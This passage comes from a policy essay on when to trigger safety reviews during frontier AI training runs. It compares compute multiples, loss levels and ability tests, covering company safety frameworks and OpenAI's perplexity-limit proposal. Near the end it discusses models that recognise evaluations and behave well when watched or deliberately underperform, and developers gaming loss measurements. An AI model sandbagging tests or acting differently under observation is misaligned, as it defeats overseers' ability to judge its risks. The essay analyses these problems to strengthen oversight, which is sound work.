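T < r^(k+1) × c, and therefore r^k × c > T / r.

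The last review takes place after more than 1/r of the run's compute has been used, whatever the total turns out to be. With r = 4 and c = 10^25, a run that stops at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP had its last review at 27% of its compute. A run that continues to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP has another review at 94%.

The improved model clause had a narrower requirement, that a review be neither too early nor too late. Let a be the earliest acceptable fraction of the run's total compute T, and b the latest. The last review at or before b × T meets the requirement if T is at least c/b and r is at most b/a. The first condition ensures that such a review exists, because the first review, at c, then comes no later than b × T. The next review after it comes later than b × T, and successive reviews are a factor of r apart, so this one comes later than b × T / r. Under the second condition, b × T / r is at least a × T,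 so the review is inside the window.

If r is greater than b/a, neighbouring reviews are further apart than the two ends of the window, so for some totals one review falls before the window and the next falls after it. A review is therefore guaranteed to fall inside the window for every run of at least c/b exactly when r ≤ b/a.

For a window from 10% to 25% of the run, r can be at most 2.5. The table applies this to the invented 400-billion-parameter model, whose total compute depends on its developer's later decisions. The first review is at 10^25 FLOP in every case.

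| What the developer ends up doing | Total | Reviews with r = 2.5 | Reviews with r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 10%, 26%, 65% | 10%, 42% |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP | 9%, 22%, 54% | 9%, 34% |
| Twice as much pretraining | 1.92 × 10^26 FLOP | 5%, 13%, 33%, 81% | 5%, 21%, 83% |

With r = 2.5, all three runs have a review between 10% and 25%, even though nobody had to predict which of the three would take place. With r = 4, the second run has no review in that range.

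Reviewers learn which review fell inside the window only after the run ends. At 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the run that will end at 1.16 × 10^26 looks the same as the one that will end at 1.92 × 10^26, so they have to treat every review as if it fell inside the window.

The guarantee also applies only to runs of at least c/b, which is 4 × 10^25 FLOP here. For example, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has its first review halfway through. To cover every run above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would have to start reviews at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and would then also review some runs that stop below the threshold.

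Computer scientists solve a similar problem with the doubling trick. Some learning algorithms, such as those that choose which of several adverts to show next, need to know in advance how many choices they will make, because this determines how long they should experiment. A programmer who does not know the number can run the algorithm as if it were 100, restart it for another 200 if there are more choices to make, then for 400, and so on. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) proves that such schedules preserve some performance guarantees, weakened by a constant factor, but not others. The corresponding drawback for a training run whose total compute is unknown is that it needs extra reviews.

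### How many reviews it takes

A smaller multiple gives more certainty but requires more reviews. The last column below assumes that a run is equally likely to stop at any point between two reviews on a logarithmic scale of compute.

| Multiple r | Reviews from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP | The last review falls after more than | Average position of the last review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 10 | 60% of the run | 78% |
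| 2 | 7 | 50% | 72% |
| 2.5 | 6 | 40% | 65% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 54% |
| 6 | 3 | 17% | 47% |

The top row is for the window of 15% to 25% that the improved clause required. The developer that expected a total between 6 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP could not meet that clause with a single review. Three reviews are enough, at 1.5 × 10^25, 2.5 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The first covers totals up to 10^26, the second covers totals from there to about 1.7 × 10^26, and the third covers larger totals in the expected range.

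In a single large run, most of the six reviews fall close together early in the run. If a run takes 100 days to reach 10^27 FLOP at a steady speed, the reviews for r = 2.5 fall on about days 1, 3, 6, 16, 39 and 98. Pausing training for two weeks of tests at each review would add 84 days. If training continued during the tests, the testers would receive the fourth checkpoint around the time they finished testing the first.

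The regulator can avoid most of this by starting each developer's reviews above the amount of compute used to train its last reviewed model. If that model used 10^26 FLOP and the new run uses similar methods, only the reviews at 1.6 × 10^26, 3.9 × 10^26 and 9.8 × 10^26 remain, and the added time falls to 42 days. This relies on the new model resembling the old one at the same amount of compute, which is doubtful if the developer has changed its data or algorithms.

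Reviews can also vary in depth. Anthropic (2023) allowed for this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Staff could give a model a simple multiple-choice test first, and evaluate it more thoroughly only if it did well.

A constant counting error does little harm to the schedule. If a developer's count is 20% too low throughout the run, every review comes at 1.25 times the intended compute, but the multiple between reviews is still r, so the last one still falls after more than 1/r of the run. An error that changes during the run does more harm. Under the European Commission's 30% tolerance, the true compute could be 30% below the reported figure at one review and 30% above it at the next, which would stretch a multiple of 2.5 to about 4.6. The developer should therefore have to use the same counting method throughout.

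### The multiples that companies promised

Several AI companies once promised tests on a schedule like this. They counted effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. If a model's training methods are three times as efficient as the reference methods, its effective compute is three times the compute it used.

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. It also promised to test them every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable with hardly any extra training.

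Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning, with a safety buffer of six. A model that only just set off the warning should still need about six times its effective compute to reach the level of real concern. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning at one test and then trains to four times its effective compute before the next. It is then a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 below the level of concern, so training can continue for half as long again as it has already run while testers work. This gives testers enough time late in a run but very little early on. In a 100-day run, tests that begin on day 25 have until about day 37, but tests that begin on day 6 have only three days.

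Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 had the smallest multiple, two, and its other trigger was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

These promises left open the starting point for measuring increases in compute. The first version of Anthropic's policy mentioned an increase without naming the model to measure it from. By version 2.2, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, and required a new assessment if the model had at least four times the effective compute. The multiple was therefore measured across the company's series of models and did not restart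 with each training run.

Suppose the last assessed model had an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Under Anthropic's rule, the next comprehensive assessment would be due at 2.4 × 10^26, so a new run that ended at 2 × 10^26 would not trigger one on the basis of compute alone. A schedule that started at 10^25 within each run and repeated at every fourfold increase would require reviews of that run at 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26. Anthropic's rule ensures that no model exceeds four times the effective compute of one the company has assessed. But the assessed model may come from a different run, with different data and perhaps different behavior, so it provides weaker evidence about the new model than an earlier checkpoint from the same run would.

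None of the three companies seems to use a multiple any longer:

| Company | First multiple of effective compute | Its companion | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | every three months | a report every three to six months, plus extra analyses of some models |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | every three months of fine-tuning progress | an assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release, and again after material gains |
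| OpenAI | 2 | a major algorithmic breakthrough | an assessment of deployments that might reach a dangerous capability, or of a chosen checkpoint if forecasts justify it |

For Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the last column uses the versions that METR quoted in December 2025. METR's comparison also includes Naver, a South Korean company, which aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Naver treated compute as an indicator of that increase. The EU's Code of Practice lists training compute as one possible trigger for lighter tests but doesn't set an amount.

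Anthropic gave up its schedule in two steps. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. The company also dropped the sixfold buffer because it no longer thought the science of evaluations was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. That is a fair objection to any precise number, including 2.5, but the guarantee about the timing of the last review requires only a compute count.

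The second step was version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of risk. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. This argument supports reconsidering a promise to pause more clearly than it supports ending the use of compute to decide when to test.

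Four revisions followed, the latest on 8 July 2026, and none restored the multiple. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and some that it uses internally. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These duties depend on a date, a release or internal use, so a model that is still in training and not yet in use does not trigger them, however much compute it has used.

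Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve such policies and found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. They point out that outsiders can hardly tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat unless a company records its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic recorded its reasons in 2024. But companies adopted all these schedules voluntarily and could replace them whenever they chose, so their disappearance is weak evidence about whether a regulator could make one work.

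### When compute and ability drift apart

A schedule based on compute is useful only if abilities grow with compute in some regular way. Heim and Koessler respond to a critique by the researcher Sara Hooker, who questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Her concern is reasonable for fixed amounts, because algorithms keep improving.

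How fast algorithms improve is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about 4. Anthropic uses 3 in a worked example in its current policy, where compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold.

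Suppose a regulator sets the first review at 10^25 FLOP and wants later models to reach it at the same level of ability. After two years, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP on the central estimate, but the interval runs from 3.6 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a more than eightfold range.

Heim and Koessler add that lowering a threshold brings in smaller developers with less money for compliance. They think a threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, since society may also get better at dealing with a given ability. They also mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the largest known model. If the largest run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, c would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

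Algorithmic progress affects the multiple, r, less than it affects the starting point. Most of this progress happens between runs, when a developer adopts a new design, and the methods usually stay the same within one stretch of pretraining. If a run's methods are three times as efficient as last year's, reviews at 2.5 × 10^25 and 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP correspond to 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP of last year's compute. Both figures triple, so the ratio between them is still 2.5.

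This schedule works poorly when the training method changes during a run, above all when reinforcement learning begins. For example, a base model might get 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and then 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.36 × 10^26. With c = 10^25 and r = 2.5, the last review is at 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP and the next would be at 1.56 × 10^26, so there is no review during reinforcement learning. The guarantee still holds, because the last review is at 46% of the run's total compute, above the 40% minimum. But the model at that review could only predict text, and the finished model may be able to operate a computer.

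Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length before it answers, and longer work often produces better answers from the same weights. The 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token, so an answer with 1,000 tokens of working takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP and one with 100,000 tokens takes a hundred times as much. METR notes that the results of tests of AI agents can depend on how much of this computation the testers use. Reviewers should therefore test with a generous amount. One per cent of the compute for pretraining this model would be enough to generate about 12 million of the longer answers.

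That helps when a review takes place, but a developer that relies on longer reasoning may also train a smaller model and reach fewer review points. GPT-5 is a likely example. If GPT-4.5 had been the last reviewed model, at roughly 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a rule requiring the next review at four times that raw compute would have applied to GPT-5 only at 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which it probably never reached. A schedule that restarts with each run would still have applied. A regulator that counts raw compute should therefore be wary of measuring each multiple from the developer's previous model, even though doing so requires fewer reviews.

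Defenders of compute reply that, as with the legal thresholds, it is needed only to trigger a review, not to judge the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) agree in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They add that risk estimates would in theory be the best basis for choosing safeguards but are still too unreliable, so the choice has to rely on capability tests for now.

The reply works well for a model that has used a lot of compute and turns out to be harmless, because the review only delays the developer. It works less well for a model that becomes dangerous between two review points, as in the reinforcement-learning example, because then there is no review to correct the mistake.

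The time limits in the companies' old policies were a partial remedy. METR reports that in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic measured improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. A regulator could likewise require a review at the next multiple of compute or three months after the last review, whichever came first. A three-month reinforcement-learning stage would then get at least one review, though a six-week stage could still get none.

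### Effective compute and the trouble with auditing it

Measuring effective compute would in principle correct directly for better algorithms. The developer chooses a reference method and works out how much compute it would have needed to produce an equally good model. Suppose the reference method reaches a certain loss on a set of test texts with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a new method reaches the same loss with 1.3 × 10^25. The new model then has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times what it actually used. A review set at 4 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore due now, rather than when the new method has actually used that much.

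If the schedule uses effective compute, c can stay the same from year to year, and a developer cannot put off a review by finding a more efficient method. The measure can also include gains from fine-tuning if the developer tests the model after that stage.

Auditing a figure for effective compute takes more work than reading a compute count, and the result depends on the test used. If the new method has the same effect as tripling compute on ordinary text and multiplying it by five on program code, a developer that has used 10^25 FLOP can report an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25. Only the second figure is past a review point at 4 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler find no agreement on which measure of performance to use, or on when in a model's development to apply it. Loss changes smoothly with compute but may not reflect what matters in the world. Scores on tests of ability can jump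 suddenly, and a developer can manipulate them by training a model to do badly.

Small disagreements about performance also lead to large disagreements about compute. If quadrupling compute lowers the loss by 7%, a 1% error in the loss changes the estimate of effective compute by about a fifth.

Nobody has trained a model at the largest scale with last year's method, so the developer has to estimate the reference by extending a curve from smaller runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from improvements that are worth more at larger scales, and that the measured progress depended strongly on the reference. Two honest auditors who use different references could therefore reach different multiples for the same model.

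An auditor would need the developer's experiments and test data to check any of this, and these show how far the developer's methods are ahead of its rivals'. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is promising but advise regulators against using it for now. They consider it most suitable inside companies, which have the necessary tools and data.

A regulator could still make some use of effective compute without relying on it. The law could require reviews at fixed multiples of ordinary training compute, and an earlier review if the developer's own estimate of effective compute reached the next multiple first. If the developer underestimated its effective compute, it might miss the earlier review, but the review set by ordinary compute would still fall due on time.

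## Measuring progress by the model's loss or abilities

A rule could tie safety reviews to the model's performance instead of the compute used to train it. During a run, the developer can measure how well the model predicts text, or test what it can do by giving it tasks.

### What loss measures

If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as p falls. For example, if a model gives three successive tokens of program code probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, its losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the average is 1.07.

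This average is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, or about 2.9 here, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5.

Researchers often describe how loss falls with compute by the formula

L = E + A × C^(−α)

In the formula L = E + A × C^(−α), L is the loss and C is the training compute. Researchers fit A and α to the results of earlier runs. E is the loss that would remain however long training continued, because text is partly unpredictable. For instance, two programmers may give the same variable different names, and the preceding code may not show which name comes next. The other term, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The formula suits a series of finished models better than different points in a single run,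 where the learning rate also affects the loss.

Most of the reduction in loss comes early in a run. With an illustrative scaling exponent of α = 0.05, going from 1% to 25% of the run's compute cuts the reducible loss by about 15%. Going from 25% to 100% multiplies it by 4^(−0.05), or 0.93, a cut of only about 7%. The model may still go from harmless to dangerous during that last 7% reduction.

### A fraction of the loss, or a level

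A rule could require a review once the loss has fallen by a set fraction of its total drop. A quarter would be far too early. If a run's loss starts at 11.5 and ends at 0.8, it has fallen a quarter of the way at 8.8, when the model has probably learned little more than which tokens are common. A higher fraction would trigger the review later, but the rule would still need an endpoint for measuring the drop. The endpoint could be the run's final loss, which depends on the unknown total compute, or the floor, E, which is also unknown.

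Here are two invented curves that a developer might fit to the same results:

| Compute | Loss if E = 0.3 and α = 0.05 | Loss if E = 0.6 and α = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.836 | 0.838 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.767 | 0.768 |

The curves differ by at most 0.002 over a sixteenfold range of compute, so they could hardly be distinguished by measurement. Suppose a review is due 80% of the way from a loss of 2.0 to the floor. If the floor is 0.6, the review is due at a loss of 0.88, which the model reached at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the floor is 0.3, the review is due at 0.64, which would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, far more than any run has used so far.

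An absolute level of loss needs neither the floor nor the total. The model clause would become:

*A developer shall not train a model below a loss of 0.80 on the agreed test text before the model passes a safety review.*

This version also adjusts for better algorithms. If a developer finds methods that need a third as much compute, the review comes after a third as much compute, because that is when the model reaches 0.80. The regulator gets much of the benefit of measuring effective compute without having to agree on a reference method.

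A review set at a single loss level can still fall anywhere in a run. On the first curve, a run that ends at a loss of 0.81 has no review, while one that continues to 0.70 has its only review after about 1% of its compute. Using a series of levels addresses this problem and resembles a schedule with reviews at fixed multiples of compute. Reviews at 0.84, 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72 would come at about 2.1 × 10^25, 10^26, 5.3 × 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, each between 4.7 and 6.2 times the one before. The multiples grow as the loss nears the floor, so the regulator would have to narrow the steps between levels over time.

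The loss has to be measured precisely. Near a loss of 0.80 on the same curve, an error of 0.005 shifts the compute at which the review happens by about a fifth. That shift is tolerable compared with the errors in some outside estimates of a run's total compute, but this sensitivity rules out comparing losses measured on different test texts.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure of AI progress. Reuters reported that Sam Altman backed the idea and called for the industry to agree on common limits. OpenAI had tracked the measure internally for years and now published its scores from GPT-3.5 onwards, even though competitors can use them to see where it stands.

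The scores come from text held out of the training data. Pachocki used scores on OpenAI's internal codebase because the company currently relies on them most to judge its pretraining. The table below shows how he connected the scores to abilities. Its middle column converts each score to a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or abilities |
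|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, capable of fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, able to make good use of written reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | "transformative" abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further transformative abilities expected, of unknown kind |

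The whole range from an early chatbot to a model that produces new mathematics spans ten percentage points of the score. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He adds that researchers may not be testing for the ones that come next.

Pachocki's argument for a limit starts with mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before a model at about 0.76 began to solve them one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, with AI finding simple improvements that people have missed. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

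He therefore proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. By the time anyone first uses a model in the next range, he also wants developers to have agreed on how to evaluate such models and how to attack one another's safety cases to find weak points.

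Pachocki himself lists four difficulties. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It also does not reflect advances outside pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. And because nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach, progress will appear to slow as models approach it, although each small drop in perplexity will then mean a larger leap in ability.

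OpenAI followed this on 30 November by stating two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though these limits can change as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models, because this has become harder as models have become more capable.

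Pachocki's proposal sets no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS points out. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that it also leaves the milestone undefined and names neither a way of measuring it nor anyone to check the result. The follow-up narrows the milestone to monitorability but gives no test for it. Neither the proposal nor the follow-up says whether the limit applies to a model still in training or only to a finished base model (the model after pretraining).

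The last gap matters most for a safety review. A developer can measure loss throughout pretraining, so a limit could work as a hold point, with training stopping when the model reaches that level. But under Pachocki's version, the hold would last until researchers had developed a better way of monitoring AI, which could take years, and no review of that particular model would end it sooner. The second principle in OpenAI's follow-up is closer to the model clause, since a developer could continue by showing that its own safeguards were good enough.

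### How much time a limit would leave

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published scores, which cover 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after the trend changed in February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate. At the later rate it would take less than five months, which would give competing companies little time to negotiate a limit.

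Whether the faster rate will last depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the fall to long-term investment in research and compute and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. If this is right, the curve may flatten again once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research. A review tied to a fixed level would come due when the model reached that level, whether or not the curve flattened, so a regulator would not have to forecast the date.

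The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this worry in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), doubts that Ord is right but concedes that it is possible. He notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small.

Sampling error from a small test set would probably not produce a fall this large by itself. If the test text had 100,000 tokens and their losses typically varied by 2 around the average, the uncertainty in the average would be about 2/√100,000, or 0.006. Code within one file repeats itself, so the true figure would be larger, but using the same text for every model cancels part of the error. A systematic difference is harder to rule out. If newer models had trained on more code that resembled OpenAI's own, they would predict this text better without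 improving as much at everything else.

### Years in which the loss hardly moved

OpenAI's graph provides the strongest evidence against relying on loss alone. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

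Models became much more capable in those years. METR, a research organisation, measures models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, based on how long a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, twice the figure for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 could therefore handle tasks about 90 times as long as GPT-4 could. A review set for a loss slightly below GPT-4's might have missed all of that growth.

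A broader measure, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, shows a similar pattern. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that the best scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The change came mainly from OpenAI's models, the same ones whose loss was almost flat.

OpenAI replies that perplexity should be one measurement among several. That answers the objection to a general limit on development, but loss may still be a poor trigger for reviews during a run. While the model practises tasks in reinforcement learning, its ability to predict ordinary text may stay the same or even get worse, so reviews triggered by loss could all take place before the model learns to use tools.

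PYMNTS reports another doubt, from researchers at Google DeepMind, who say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. A model can predict false statements very well if people often write them. This matters less if a regulator uses the score to decide when to examine the model rather than to grade it, because inaccurate models can be dangerous too.

Loss has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it also reflects how efficiently the compute is used. A METR employee, speaking personally in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, calls loss much better than compute alone because more efficient use of compute appears to be a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, considers loss a natural measure for limits under many systems of pacing, meaning agreements to slow AI development to a speed that safety work can match.

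### Making scores comparable and hard to manipulate

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* notes that changing the vocabulary size is enough to change a model's perplexity. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second's makes longer tokens and produces 225, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.89. That difference of 0.09 is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

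The same problem can arise within one company. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph does not correct for the larger vocabulary the company adopted with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the test code into fewer tokens, it would have raised the loss per token and hidden some of the progress after GPT-4.

Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agrees that scores from different companies are not directly comparable, but his company has shown one way to compare them. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's held-out code and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so their figures can be compared directly. For other companies, Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. In the example above, both models would score 0.29 bits per byte if each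 character took up one byte.

Even in a common unit, losses can be compared across companies only if they are measured on the same text. Mowshowitz thinks that companies should publish their scores even if such comparisons are impossible at first, because the change from one model to the next within a family is already informative. A regulator could use those changes for a while, setting a separate level for each developer based on its last reviewed model. On 4 December, Anthropic published its loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and the curve also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for purposes such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says that limits based on it have drawbacks that a complete system would need to mitigate.

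One danger is that developers would manipulate the measurement. Under a loss limit, a developer would want a worse score so that its review came later, whereas on ordinary benchmarks developers are tempted to make their models look better than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that one could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would have a high loss on text containing that letter.

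If one token in 1,000 of the test text contained a z and such a model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion, its average loss would rise by about 0.02. That equals nearly a year of progress at the rate before 2026, though the change hardly affects what the model can do. An inspector who looked at the loss token by token would catch this trick. Subtler versions, such as leaving one programming language or an unusual way of formatting code out of the training data, would be easier to pass off as ordinary choices.

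Larsen and colleagues still consider loss harder to manipulate than a promise to write a viable safety case, because loss is a concrete measurement. They analyse a simple version of OpenAI's idea, in which developers would train no model to a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development, and that loss limits could be part of a better system.

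### Abilities as the trigger

A review can instead fall due when the model can do something specific, such as break into a well-defended computer network without help. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers tests of this kind. They cover what loss misses, including the effects of reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning, and they measure what regulators are worried about.

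In Koessler and colleagues' proposal, a regulator or company chooses the threshold by first deciding how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage. It then maps the steps by which a model could contribute to that harm and sets the threshold at the level of ability where the risk would pass the limit. The proposal concerns decisions about safeguards, but the same threshold could determine when to hold a review, preferably with a margin so that testers see the model before it reaches the dangerous level.

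A rule can use ability thresholds even if the run's total compute is unknown, but it has to set how often to test the model, because a developer cannot know that the model has crossed a threshold until somebody runs the test. The rule could require tests at fixed multiples of compute. Falling loss could also prompt extra tests, since a developer can calculate loss on a small test text in minutes and repeat this every day.

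Testing takes little compute. Suppose testers give the 400-billion-parameter model 500 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 200,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to at most 10^9 tokens, or 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than 0.001% of the model's pretraining compute.

The larger expense in testing a model's abilities is people's time. Establishing that a task takes a skilled person 16 hours requires paying skilled people to do it. Having three people attempt each of 100 such tasks would take 4,800 hours, well over two years of work for one person, and the tasks stop being useful for measuring progress once models can solve nearly all of them. Anthropic's three-month schedule pushed staff towards frequent tests rather than thorough ones, which suggests that skilled testers may be scarcer than chips.

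The results can also be imprecise. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee reports, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left testers little evidence of where its abilities ended. If a rule had required a review at 16 hours, nobody could have said whether the model had reached that point. The difficulty has continued, according to the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

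Even a good test produces errors near the threshold. Suppose a review is due once a model solves at least 20 of 100 tasks. A model whose true success rate is 15% would trigger the review by luck about one time in ten, and a model whose true rate is 25% would fail to trigger it about as often. Missing a review is the dangerous error, so a cautious regulator would set the trigger below the level of ability that concerns it and accept some unnecessary reviews.

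Using more tasks reduces that kind of error but does not help if the model recognises that it is being tested. Such a model might behave well because it is being watched, or fail on purpose if it has learned that success leads to restrictions. Pachocki expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to become more aware of when they are being evaluated or trained, and expects today's main ways of checking alignment to work less well on them.

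Deliberate underperformance is less of a problem for loss than for ability tests, because pretraining penalises a base model for holding back its best predictions. Reviewers can make it harder for a model to underperform on ability tests by using realistic tasks and by briefly training a copy of the model to succeed at similar ones. Neither method proves that the tests have measured the model's full ability. If the model may recognise the test, a low score should therefore count for less than a high one, and a review already due because of compute or loss should go ahead even if the score is low.

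### Judging a half-trained model fairly

The learning rate is usually still high in the middle of pretraining, so a checkpoint's loss and abilities look worse than they would after a short decay. Testers who examined the checkpoint as it was would underestimate what someone could do with the weights, including a thief with enough chips to finish the training.

Reviewers should test a decayed copy of the model, which the developer trains a little further while lowering the learning rate to zero. The developer should also teach the copy to follow instructions and use tools, since a model that can only continue text will fail many tests for reasons unrelated to the abilities being tested. If no hold applies, the developer can keep training the original during the tests.

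For the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, a copy taken at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP with a 10% decay needs an extra 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.8% of the planned pretraining. That takes less than three days on the full cluster of a 100-day run. A 5% decay would need about half as much compute, with some loss of quality. The later training requires additional compute, but a short course of it should be enough to reveal the main abilities.

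In *IMU-1*, the report on small models, a 20% decay lowered the loss by about 2%. With α = 0.05, the same reduction without the decay would take at least 1.5 times as much compute. On that estimate, testing the undecayed checkpoint at the quarter mark would be like testing a finished model that had used a third less compute. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a frontier model.

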